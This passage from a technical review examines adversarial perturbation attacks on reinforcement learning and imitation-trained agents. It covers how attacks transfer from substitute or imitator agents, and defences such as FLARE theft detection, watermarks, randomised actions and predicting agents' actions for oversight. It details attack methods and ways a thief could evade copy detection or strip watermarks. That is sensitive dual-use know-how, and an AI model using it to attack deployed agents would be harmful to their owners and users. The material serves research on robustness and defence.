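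They then attacked both classifiers with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the input in many small steps along the gradient and keeps the total change within a limit. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the attack reduced the policy-gradient classifier's accuracy from 88.5% to 56%. It reduced the accuracy of an ordinary classifier with the same architecture from 90.7% to 5%. The ordinary classifier's gradients pointed in similar directions from one step of the attack to the next. The policy-gradient classifier's gradients were about a sixth as large and often pointed in conflicting directions, so the attack made little progress.

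Stronger tests removed almost all of this advantage. Under AutoAttack, a standard collection of more adaptable attacks, accuracy in one test was 16.7% for the policy-gradient classifier and 15.4% for the ordinary one. Under an attack that uses no gradients, both scored about 12%. The training had therefore mainly made harmful perturbations harder to find with PGD.

A small loss gradient can also give a false impression of safety. With two classes, the loss gradient is $-(1-p)\nabla_x g$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. At $p = 0.99$, it is a hundredth the size of the gap's gradient, $\nabla_x g$, so a confident classifier can have a nearly flat loss even if a small perturbation would close its gap. Zou and colleagues prove that the gap can't shrink by more than the distance the attack moves the input, multiplied by the gap's steepest slope nearby, and that slope can be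 steep even where the loss is nearly flat.

The experiment also differs from the training of a game-playing agent. Each image is a separate decision with an immediate reward, and Zou and colleagues trained no value-based classifier for comparison. Training by policy gradient took 2,000 passes through the data instead of 100, which could have changed the gradients. It also weighted each image by how often the classifier guessed it correctly, because wrong guesses earned no reward and caused no update. With ten classes and half the guesses random, an image whose correct label had a probability of 0.99 had about ten times the weight of one at 0.01.

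These results still suggest caution about the comparison by Huang and colleagues, whose attack used a single gradient step. If training with A3C or TRPO also makes gradients less reliable, agents trained with those algorithms may have looked more resistant than they were. It would be fairer to attack every agent with several methods, including one that doesn't use gradients, and compare the agents by the most damaging attack on each.

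## Whether a substitute trained with the same algorithm makes attacks transfer better

An attacker without the target's weights can compute perturbations on a substitute agent and hope they also work on the target. Chen and colleagues claim that more of them transfer when the substitute was trained with the same algorithm as the target. If so, an attacker has a practical reason to identify the algorithm first.

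### Why perturbations transfer

The fast gradient sign method moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction that narrows the substitute's action gap. Whether this also narrows the target's gap depends on how often the two agents' gradients have the same sign. Let $p$ be the share of inputs where the signs agree, with each input weighted by the size of the target's gradient there. If both agents prefer the same action and are close to switching to the same alternative, the target's gap $g$ shrinks by about

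$$\epsilon\,(2p-1)\,\|\nabla_x g\|_1$$

The attack is as strong as one computed with the target's own weights at $p = 1$, and does no more than random noise at $p = 0.5$. For the hypothetical agent with a gap of 0.1 and a gradient norm of 50, an attacker who has the agent's weights needs a perturbation of 0.002 to change its action. An attacker using a substitute needs 0.004 at $p = 0.75$ and 0.01 at $p = 0.6$.

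The size of the substitute's gradient doesn't appear in the formula. Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, likewise require only that the substitute's gradient match the target's up to a constant factor. Earlier work explained transfer by similar decision boundaries, meaning that both networks switch between outputs at about the same inputs. Inkawhich and colleagues think this condition is stricter than necessary and that the substitute only has to learn a related task, because it will then use the same input features.

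A shared algorithm could raise $p$ by making two agents rely on the same objects. In Beylier and colleagues' Breakout experiments, DQN and QR-DQN agents relied far more on the bricks than A2C and PPO agents did. Much of a perturbation computed on a DQN agent might therefore fall on bricks that a PPO agent largely ignores. But A2C and PPO agents had similar profiles, so a substitute trained with another algorithm from the same family might work as well as one trained with the same algorithm. The task also limits how different the agents can be, since any competent Pong agent has to respond to the ball.

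### Substitutes trained independently of the target

Huang and colleagues tested how well attacks transferred between DQN, TRPO and A3C agents in four Atari games. In the matched condition, the attacker knew the target's algorithm, settings and network architecture, but not its random starting weights. In the mismatched condition, the attacker used an agent trained with one of the other two algorithms. The researchers tried every pairing of their best agents.

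Attacks with the target's own weights did the most damage, followed by attacks from a matched substitute and then a mismatched one. In most games, attacks from mismatched substitutes still lowered the score significantly, especially with larger perturbations. The formula predicts this because a larger $\epsilon$ can make up for a lower $p$.

All the agents had the same architecture, so differences in architecture can't explain the advantage of matching the algorithm. The small number of agents is again a weakness. Seaquest had only one A3C agent, so that agent had no matched substitute.

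The advantage nearly disappeared under an L1 constraint, which limits only the total change to the image and so lets the attacker concentrate it in a few pixels. For most games and algorithms, attacks computed on mismatched substitutes then did almost as much damage as attacks computed on the target's own weights. This is probably because the attack only requires that the same pixels influence both agents most. The fake ball in the Pong example should mislead any agent that tracks the real one, but a person watching the screen could also see it. Matching the algorithm may therefore matter most to an attacker who has to keep every change faint.

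### Matching the algorithm or copying the agent

Chen and colleagues attacked Pong agents trained with each of their five algorithms. They used the fast gradient sign method to generate 1,000 perturbations from each substitute, and repeated each experiment three times. Attacks succeeded more often when the substitute was trained with the same algorithm as the target. They suggest this is because agents trained with the same algorithm have more similar gradients, but they don't report measuring the gradients.

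The perturbations were large. At $\epsilon = 0.15$, each pixel changes by about 38 of the 255 steps between black and white, assuming pixel values run from 0 to 1. Even attacks made with a poor substitute would probably succeed at that size. The hypothetical agent with a gap of 3 and a gradient norm of 300 would change its action once $p$ exceeded 0.53, although the formula is unreliable for such large changes. An experiment at this strength can't show how much matching the algorithm helps an attacker limited to changes of 0.001.

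Attacks generally succeeded less often against PPO agents. Chen and colleagues attribute this to PPO's greater robustness and cite Huang and colleagues, who tested TRPO and A3C but not PPO.

Chen and colleagues describe the matched substitute as a copy that had learned from the target's behaviour, and the mismatched substitutes as shadow agents trained from scratch. The substitutes therefore differed in both algorithm and exposure to the target, and either difference could have produced the higher success rate. In CartPole, a shadow agent with the target's algorithm often behaved quite differently from the target, which suggests that the copying was important.

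Other experiments supply the missing combinations, though with different games and targets:

| | Substitute imitates the target | Substitute trained independently |
|---|---|---|
| Same algorithm | Chen and colleagues, matched | Huang and colleagues, matched; Inkawhich and colleagues, surrogate |
| Different algorithm | Inkawhich and colleagues, imitator | Huang and colleagues, mismatched; Chen and colleagues, mismatched |

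Inkawhich and colleagues attacked DQN and PPO agents in Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. Their attacker can alter the frames that reach the agent and eavesdrop on some of the signals between the agent and its environment, but can't enter the environment. An attacker who sees frames and actions trains an imitator, an ordinary classifier that predicts the target's next action. The researchers deliberately gave the imitator a different architecture from the target's. They compared it with a surrogate, an agent with the target's algorithm and architecture, trained in the target's environment.

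Attacks made with the imitator did about as much damage as those made with the surrogate in all four games. The imitator used no reinforcement learning algorithm that could match the target's, and it learned in the same way from DQN and PPO targets. The targets had trained on frames with random noise, so sensitivity to any disturbance is unlikely to explain the result. Behzadan and Hsu's CartPole attacks also suggest that attacks can transfer without a matching algorithm, since they used one learning method to copy DQN, A2C and PPO agents.

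An attacker who cannot observe the target's actions can instead train a network to predict the next frame. Attacks computed on this network were usually weaker than those computed on the surrogate, but in Breakout they were about as strong. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute this to the fact that nothing in Breakout moves by chance or under an opponent's control, so predicting the next frame mostly means predicting the agent's move. The frame predictor's outputs and training objective were nothing like the target's, which supports the view that training a substitute on a related task is enough for attacks to transfer.

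These experiments don't pair a DQN surrogate with a PPO target, or the reverse, so they can't show how much a surrogate loses when its algorithm is wrong. They do show that an attacker can often succeed without knowing the target's algorithm. Chen and colleagues' classifier needs the target's actions, and an attacker who computes a new perturbation for every frame must read the frames. An attacker who can do both already has the data to train an imitator, which requires one network instead of the classifier's 250 shadow agents.

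Inkawhich and colleagues also found that an attack that refines the perturbation in several steps transferred no better than a single-step attack. They suggest that the extra steps fit the perturbation to the substitute's peculiarities. Even two agents trained with the same algorithm gather different experience, and may respond differently to a perturbation tailored to one of them.

### Transfer between imitation-trained robot policies

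The most detailed figures come from Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* They studied robot arms that learn from human demonstrations without any reward, so their algorithms are outside the three families of reinforcement learning. The five methods were:

- Vanilla BC, which predicts the demonstrator's action directly.
- LSTM-GMM, which adds a memory and can represent several alternative actions.
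- IBC, which learns to score actions and searches for the one with the best score.
- Diffusion Policy, which starts from random noise and refines it into a sequence of actions.
- VQ-BET, which uses a transformer to choose from a learned vocabulary of movements.

The arm had to lift a cube (Lift), move a can to another bin (Can) or fit a square nut over a rod (Square). The attacker used the substitute to compute one fixed pattern for each camera, with a limit of 0.0625 per pixel, and added it to every image from that camera. The table gives the target's success rate under attack, so lower numbers mean better transfer. Bold marks results for a substitute trained separately with the same algorithm as the target.

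| Task | Source of the pattern | Vanilla BC | LSTM-GMM | IBC | Diffusion Policy | VQ-BET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | Random noise | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lift | Vanilla BC | **0.77** | 0.34 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Lift | LSTM-GMM | 1.00 | **0.23** | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Lift | IBC | 1.00 | 0.11 | **0.83** | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Lift | Diffusion Policy | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.77 | **0.97** | 1.00 |
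| Lift | VQ-BET | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 1.00 | **1.00** |
| Can | Random noise | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Can | Vanilla BC | **0.02** | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| Can | LSTM-GMM | 0.24 | **0.48** | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Can | IBC | 0.47 | 0.57 | **0.03** | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Can | Diffusion Policy | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.02 | **0.00** | 0.50 |
| Can | VQ-BET | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.50 | **0.30** |
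| Square | Random noise | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Square | Vanilla BC | **0.07** | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| Square | LSTM-GMM | 0.47 | **0.00** | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| Square | IBC | 0.63 | 0.01 | **0.00** | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Square | Diffusion Policy | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 | **0.12** | 0.22 |
| Square | VQ-BET | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.87 | **0.10** |

Kalra and colleagues conclude that attacks generally transfer best when the substitute is matched, meaning trained with the same algorithm as the target. The figures for the Can and Square tasks support this. IBC could hardly do either task even without an attack, so it is best left out as both source and target. Across the other four methods and both tasks, the average task success rate was 0.77 under random noise, 0.43 under attacks from a mismatched substitute and 0.14 under attacks from a matched one.

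But an attacker who used Diffusion Policy against every target, without identifying the target's algorithm, would have reduced the average success rate to 0.13. Against LSTM-GMM in Can, Diffusion Policy cut success to 0.11, while the matched substitute left it at 0.48. Diffusion Policy targets are also the clearest case for matching. In Square, another Diffusion Policy agent lowered their success rate to 0.12, while no other substitute lowered it below 0.87. Diffusion Policy was the best substitute overall partly because it was the only one that worked against Diffusion Policy targets.

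The attacker would have to know in advance which substitute works best, but could find out by testing substitutes on their own agents. The averages are also uncertain, because each matched figure comes from 60 runs and each mismatched figure from 90, and results often varied widely between seeds.

A matched attacker also had the target's network architecture, so the advantage may not come from the algorithm alone. All five methods used the same type of image encoder, though, which may have made mismatched attacks more successful. The methods also differ from one another more than A2C, ACER and ACKTR do, so matching could matter less among those three.

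A fixed pattern is convenient because the attacker can prepare it in advance. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that detect intrusions in computer networks. One fixed change to the measured features of the traffic is meant to make malicious connections look benign. The attacker has the agent's weights and may alter only some features, because the others must stay as they are or are determined by the altered ones. If the attacker used a substitute instead, $p$ would depend only on the features the attacker can change, so the two agents could differ a great deal in how they respond to the other features without affecting transfer.

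### When the attack method matters more than the match

He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer to produce perturbations that account for earlier states, actions and perturbations. In the black-box version, the transformer learns from recorded attacks on substitutes. The substitute for Pong was an A2C agent with a different network architecture from the targets'.

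| Target in Pong | Score without attack | Gradient sign, target's weights | Gradient sign, A2C substitute | Transformer, A2C substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19.8 | −20.3 | 18.4 | −18.3 |
| A3C | 21.0 | −20.4 | 20.3 | −18.5 |
| TRPO | 20.6 | −20.5 | 19.9 | −16.1 |
| PPO | 21.0 | −19.6 | 20.3 | −19.0 |

A2C is almost the same algorithm as A3C, yet the simple gradient attack lowered the A3C agent's score by less than one point, compared with about 1.5 points for the DQN agent. With the transformer, the same substitute defeated all four targets. In this experiment, the attack method mattered far more than how similar the substitute's algorithm was to the target's. The gradient attack may have transferred so poorly partly because the architectures differed, whereas Huang and colleagues had used one architecture throughout.

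He and colleagues also varied the source of the transformer's 40,000 training recordings. One set came from A2C alone, another from A2C and ACER equally, and a third from A2C, ACER and ACKTR. All three sets led to about equally effective attacks in both Pong and Qbert, although training with several substitutes took longer to converge. They conclude that the choice of substitute makes little difference. But every set included A2C, and ACER and ACKTR are closely related to it. The experiment compares one substitute with mixtures, so it can't show what would happen with DQN alone.

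Their Qbert scores also need checking. For every attack on every target, the reported average is the same with and without access to the target's weights, which is very unlikely by chance.

### Attacking without a substitute policy

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SEBA*, avoid choosing an algorithm for a substitute policy by training a shadow Q-function instead. Their attacker runs the target on altered images, records its actions and rewards, and trains the Q-function to predict the reward that will follow. The target's reaction to each altered image affects the rewards, so the Q-function learns which alterations lead to poor results. A generator network uses the Q-function's gradient to produce alterations with low predicted reward, while a discriminator helps keep the images realistic.

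The method needs neither the target's weights nor a substitute policy of the same kind. It was tested on SAC agents in simulated robotics tasks and on PPO agents in Atari games. In a task where a simulated cheetah runs, it reduced the average reward to 1.6, compared with 151 for a projected gradient attack that used the target's weights. In Atari, it did better than most attacks with access to the weights, but worse than PA-AD.

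However, the attacker needs far more contact with the target. Training ran for 20 rounds, each with 5,000 steps for the Q-function and 5,000 for the generator. A learned model of the environment supplied some of the experience, but the attacker still had to query the target for its actions. The trained generator needs no further queries. Someone who owns a copy of the product could train the generator this way, but an outsider who can only watch a robot at work would need a substitute or an imitator.

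### The missing comparison

| Study | Algorithms | Task | What the attacker knew | Effect of matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | DQN, TRPO, A3C | Four Atari games | The environment; if matched, also the algorithm, settings and architecture | Better transfer, but little difference under the L1 constraint |
| Chen and colleagues | DQN, PPO, A2C, ACER, ACKTR | Pong | The environment and the target's states and actions | Higher success, but the matched substitute was also a copy |
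| Kalra and colleagues | Five imitation methods | Three robot-arm tasks | The demonstrations; if matched, also the algorithm and architecture | Better transfer on average, but no better than always using Diffusion Policy in Can and Square |
| Inkawhich and colleagues | DQN, PPO | Four Atari games | For the imitator, only frames and actions | An imitator did about as well as a matched surrogate |
| He and colleagues | Substitutes: A2C, ACER, ACKTR; targets: DQN, A3C, TRPO, PPO | Pong, Qbert | The environment | Not isolated; one substitute did about as well as a mixture |
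| Huang, Jin and colleagues | SAC, PPO | Simulated robotics, Atari | The target's actions and rewards | No substitute policy needed |

None of these studies compares an attacker who first identifies the algorithm with one who uses several substitutes without identifying it. The second attacker could compute one perturbation from the sum of the substitutes' gradients. Suppose five substitutes each agree with the target on the sign of the gradient at 60% of inputs, and their errors are independent. The majority sign is then correct at 68% of inputs, which raises the attack from 20% to about 37% of its full strength. A single matched substitute would need 68% agreement to do as well. Real substitutes would share many of their errors, so the gain would be smaller, but training five agents takes much less work than training the classifier's shadow agents.

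The first attacker will also sometimes identify the wrong algorithm, which weakens the attack. As a rough estimate from the robot-arm figures, a classifier that is right 82% of the time, like the one in CartPole, would leave the target with an average success rate of about 0.19 in Can and Square, instead of 0.14. Always using Diffusion Policy gave 0.13.

A direct test would give both attackers the same computing budget, including the computing used for the shadow agents, and would add a third attacker who trains an imitator. It would use targets with unfamiliar settings and architectures, and perturbations small enough that attacks built on a poor substitute usually fail. It would also measure how much reward each target loses, because a perturbation can change an agent's action without reducing its reward much.

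## What defenders can do with identification, and against it

An owner who suspects theft needs to recognise one particular agent, and knowing which algorithm trained it isn't enough for that. Tekgul and Asokan designed *FLARE* for this purpose. They assume that the thief has taken the network's weights and may have retrained them to disguise the theft.

### Testing for a stolen agent

*FLARE* looks for masks, fixed patterns that mislead the owner's agent and its modified copies but not agents trained independently. The test works as follows:

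1. Train five control agents with the same algorithm and network architecture as the owner's agent.
2. Compute a mask that changes no pixel by more than 0.05. It should make the owner's agent abandon its usual actions while leaving the control agents' choices alone. The gradient for this comes from 100 random frames of one game.
3. Keep the mask if it changes the owner's agent's action in at least 80% of frames and passes a check against the control agents. Repeat until there are ten masks.
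4. Let the suspect play ten games, adding a different mask in each game to 40 consecutive frames. Show the same altered frames to the owner's agent.
5. Count how often the two agents choose the same action. A mask votes "stolen" if they agree on at least half the frames, and the majority of the ten votes decides.

The method relies on a copy making the same mistakes as the original. Tekgul and Asokan tested it on A2C, DQN and PPO agents in Pong and Ms. Pacman. Unmodified copies agreed with the originals almost every time, and the vote never identified an independent agent as a copy. They then tested whether a thief could avoid detection by altering the copy. In the table, "performance lost" is measured as a share of the gap between the stolen agent's score and the worst possible score.

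| Stolen agent | What the thief did | Votes for "stolen" | Performance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, A2C | Trained for 200 more episodes | 10 of 10 | None |
| Pong, PPO | Removed half the weights and retrained | 7 of 10 | None |
| Ms. Pacman, A2C | Trained for 200 more episodes | 6 of 10 | None |
| Ms. Pacman, PPO | Trained for 200 more episodes | 3 of 10 | 51% |
| Ms. Pacman, DQN | Trained for 200 more episodes | 2 of 10 | 87% |
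| Pong, DQN | Trained it to resist perturbations | 0 of 10 | None |

Most copies that escaped detection also played much worse. The exception was the Pong DQN agent that the thief had trained to resist perturbations. When the owner had trained the original the same way before making the masks, at least 8 of the 10 masks still detected the copy.

The evidence on false accusations is weaker. The independent agents that shared the owner's algorithm were the same control agents that had helped to shape the masks, so the experiment lacks the hardest case, a new agent trained with that algorithm. The check in step 3 is also lenient. It uses the score

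$$\text{fooling rate} \times \max_i\,(1 - \text{agreement}_i)$$

where $i$ runs over the control agents, and requires at least 0.7. Because of the maximum, a mask can pass when only one of the five control agents disagrees with the owner's.

In Pong, PPO agents seem to share weaknesses. When Tekgul and Asokan made masks without control agents, as a dishonest accuser might, other PPO agents agreed with the accuser's agent on 56% of altered frames. Tekgul and Asokan recommend that a judge try the masks on more independent PPO agents and reject the accuser's claim if those agents also match the accuser's.

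### What an algorithm label could add

The owner could use an algorithm classifier as a first filter. Suppose the owner has a PPO agent for Pong, 10% of suspects are copies of it, and half of the other suspects are independent PPO agents. If the classifier is as accurate as Chen and colleagues' was in Pong, the label "PPO" raises the probability of theft from 10% to about 18%, and any other label lowers it to about 3%. The filter would miss 14% of the copies.

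For an owner, identifying the learning algorithm is only worthwhile if they can't yet alter the suspect agent's input and have to decide whether to demand a proper test. An owner who can alter the input gets a far better answer from ten games of *FLARE* than from a classifier that requires 250 shadow agents. The classifier's label could also help a judge choose the algorithm for extra control agents when the suspect's developer won't disclose which one they used.

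Tekgul and Asokan did not test their masks on copies made by imitation. They tried to reproduce Chen and colleagues' copying method but couldn't obtain good copies, and suggest that the original tasks may have been simpler.

### Recognising a hostile opponent

A defender may want to know whether an opponent is trying to confuse it. Caulfield Curley and colleagues studied a simulated penalty kick in which some goalkeepers had learned to win by moving in ways that disrupt the kicker's network, such as contorting on the ground. The kicker received 384 numbers per time step, including the goalkeeper's joint positions and the ball's position.

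Accuracy rose from about 71% on single time steps to about 98% when an LSTM processed whole episodes. For use during play, the researchers averaged the LSTM's last 35 predictions and allowed it to output "unsure". It recognised hostile goalkeepers in 90.4% of cases and normal ones in 98.1%, and output "unsure" in the rest.

When the classifier detected an attack, the kicker replaced the goalkeeper's observed position with its position at the start of the episode, so the kicker could no longer see the confusing movements. The kicker's average win rate rose from 55.3% to 72.1%.

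The result supports using sequences, because a strange posture may look normal in one frame and suspicious only as part of a longer movement. But the labels describe what the goalkeeper had learned to do, so two goalkeepers trained with the same algorithm could receive different labels. The live test also used only three hostile and three normal goalkeepers, so the LSTM may have learned to recognise those six goalkeepers.

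### Predicting an agent's next actions

An overseer who wants to stop a dangerous action needs to predict it in time. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared how well this works for three types of agent in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets:

- Explicit planners, MuZero and Thinker, try out possible moves in a learned model of the game before acting.
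- An implicit planner, DRC, has no such model, but plays better when it has more time to compute, as if it were planning.
- A non-planning agent, IMPALA, does neither.

The predictor had to get all of the agent's next five actions right. For MuZero, it succeeded 40% of the time from the current state and action alone, and 87% of the time when it was also given MuZero's plan. If errors were independent, these figures would correspond to about 83% and 97% accuracy per action. Giving it the hidden layers of DRC and IMPALA helped only moderately.

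For DRC and IMPALA, the overseer can instead run the agent in a learned model of the game and watch what it does. With an accurate model, this worked even better than reading MuZero's or Thinker's plans. When Chung and colleagues made the model less accurate, action predictions based on plans generally lost less accuracy than those based on simulation. A planner can still follow a plan made with a flawed model, but an agent run in a flawed simulation may see situations it never met in training.

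An overseer who knows the agent's type can decide whether to use its plans or build a simulation. An algorithm label from a classifier like Chen and colleagues' would often not reveal the type, since DRC and IMPALA are both trained with actor-critic methods and differ in their networks. Both prediction methods also require access to the agent's network or its internal calculations, and someone with that access can usually see whether the agent plans.

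### Watermarks and how copies lose them

A watermark is a hidden pattern of behaviour that the owner adds during training to recognise the agent later. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Sequential Triggers for Watermarking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, placed one in a CartPole agent. They invented four states with the cart 5 units from the centre and the pole leaning 25 degrees. These states never occur in the ordinary game, because an episode ends at 2.4 units or 12 degrees.

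The four states form a loop. In each state, one of the two possible pushes earns a point and leads to the next state, while the other ends the episode. The agent practised this loop for one episode after every ten episodes of CartPole. When tested on the loop, the watermarked DQN agent scored the maximum of 500, while ordinary DQN, A2C and PPO agents averaged between 1.4 and 2.8. All four agents scored 500 in CartPole.

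Four states with two actions each allow only 16 patterns. If an unrelated deterministic agent were equally likely to have any of them, it would match the watermark by chance one time in 16. A loop of ten states would reduce this to about one time in 1,000, but longer loops take more training.

Chen and colleagues added this watermark to A2C, PPO and DQN agents and then copied them by imitation. The copies did as well as the originals in CartPole but failed the loop test, probably because they learned from ordinary games, which contain none of the four special states. Any imitation method that uses only such games should lose the watermark, whether or not the attacker has identified the algorithm.

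How the agent chooses actions also affects the test. Watermarked DQN agents did better in the loop than watermarked PPO and A2C agents, which sampled their actions and could end an episode with a single wrong push.

Newer watermarks are built into the agent's normal behaviour, so a copier would at least encounter them. *Decision Uncertainty-Oriented Watermarking (DUOW)* (2026) concerns systems that pass each task to one of several agents. When several agents are about equally suitable, the owner's secret code decides which one gets the task. The paper claims that copies inevitably inherit this pattern. A copier who knows about the scheme could choose at random between equally suitable agents, which would weaken the pattern with little loss of performance.

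For robots, *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (2025) proposes a watermark that an owner can detect from outside observations, and *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) proposes one that requires only the commands sent to the robot. The second watermark is meant to detect a service that reuses the owner's deployed policy, which is easier than recognising a new network trained to imitate that policy.

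### Detecting the observer

Chen and colleagues propose three defences against their own attack but test none of them. The first is to detect queries that look like preparation for copying. They acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that this is hard, because their attacker shows the agent only normal states.

Identification gives defenders even less to detect. Eleven sequences of 200 actions total 2,200 actions, fewer than in a long Pong episode. Someone who films a robot in public sends it no queries. Websites can recognise browser agents by how they click and scroll, but someone observing a game-playing agent may look like an ordinary player.

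Monitoring is more useful against active tests. Showing an agent the same state 299 times to see whether its action varies is unusual, and a developer could limit such repetition. The observer could then spread the test over several accounts or many similar states.

### Adding randomness to the actions

The second proposal is to make the agent's actions more random. If the developer replaces 5% of actions with random ones, a sequence of 200 contains ten replacements on average. Some replacements match the original action, so about eight actions change in Pong, which has six commands, and five in CartPole. The classifier still receives more than 190 of the agent's own choices. However, the replacements can also change the situations that follow.

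How much random actions lower an agent's score depends on the task. In the cliff-walking example, an agent on the edge would lose about 12.5 points on average from 5% random actions, on top of the 13 it otherwise loses on that route.

Behzadan and Hsu suggested randomising only between actions of similar value, though their printed algorithm has the inequality reversed and would admit the bad actions instead. Piazza and Behzadan (2021), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Policy Imitation via Constrained Randomization of Policy (CRoP)*, developed the idea. With probability $\delta$ the agent takes its usual action. Otherwise it picks at random among the alternatives whose Q-values are within $\rho$ of the usual action's, if there are any. Over $N$ steps, the expected loss is at most

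$$N(1-\delta)\rho$$

In the earlier example, with Q-values of 10.2, 10.1 and 9.9, setting $\rho = 0.15$ lets the agent take the second action but not the third. If the agent then replaces 5% of 200 actions, it loses at most 1.5 points in total. This bound assumes accurate Q-values. The developer of a PPO agent would first have to train a Q-function.

In one CartPole test, the method changed 1,345 of 2,000 actions, yet all ten episodes ran for the full 200 steps. Piazza and Behzadan also trained imitators on randomised agents in CartPole, Breakout and Space Invaders. Early in training, these imitators generally scored lower than imitators of the unaltered agents, so the defence slowed copying. Piazza and Behzadan did not test whether the defence hides the agent's learning algorithm.

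*Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles* (2020) trains a group of policies to perform well together while making any clone of the group perform badly. On average, the clones did more than five times worse than the optimal policy. But the method trains the group with a modified policy gradient, so an observer might still recognise the algorithm's family.

An observer can also adapt to randomness. With 5% random actions in Pong, a deterministic agent departs from its usual action 4.2% of the time. If the observer can show the agent each state three times and take the majority action, that action differs from the usual one only about 0.5% of the time. The observer can also add the same randomness to the shadow agents and retrain the classifier.

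In some cases, removing randomness from an agent's actions may hide its algorithm better than adding it. A developer can make a PPO agent always take its most probable action, which removes the randomness that may have helped Chen and colleagues' classifier. This usually lowers performance only slightly, unless the task rewards unpredictability. It is not known whether the classifier would then fail.

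### Keeping the algorithm secret

The third proposal is to train the agent with a new, secret algorithm. A closed-set classifier would then always name the wrong algorithm. But a small variation on PPO may produce agents that behave like PPO agents, and the label "PPO" could still be good enough for the attacker. A very different algorithm would be harder to guess, but the developer would have to invent one that works as well as the public ones.

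Keeping the algorithm secret also doesn't stop attackers who don't need to know it. Inkawhich and colleagues used imitators of the target agent, and Behzadan and Hsu used copies, to produce effective perturbations without knowing the algorithm. Secrecy would hinder an auditor who has no access to training records just as much as it hinders an attacker.

### Retraining the network to imitate the original

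A developer could also train a second network to imitate the finished agent and release only the copy. This would remove many of the internal traces of the original learning algorithm. For example, a DQN agent's copy could output action probabilities instead of Q-values, and its hidden layers would be trained by supervised learning.

If the replacement imitates the original agent perfectly, it has the same policy, so a classifier that recognised the original would recognise the replacement too. Only the replacement's errors could make the classifier fail, and a good replacement makes few. One that disagrees with the original on 1% of steps changes about two actions in 200.

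No published experiment appears to have tested whether such retraining hides the algorithm. Chen and colleagues could have run a simple version by giving their classifier the actions of a PPO network trained to imitate a DQN agent. The label "DQN" would suggest that the original agent's patterns of behaviour had survived, while "PPO" would suggest that the new training had replaced them. A stricter test would also include retrained agents among the shadow agents, since an observer who expects this disguise can train the classifier to recognise it.
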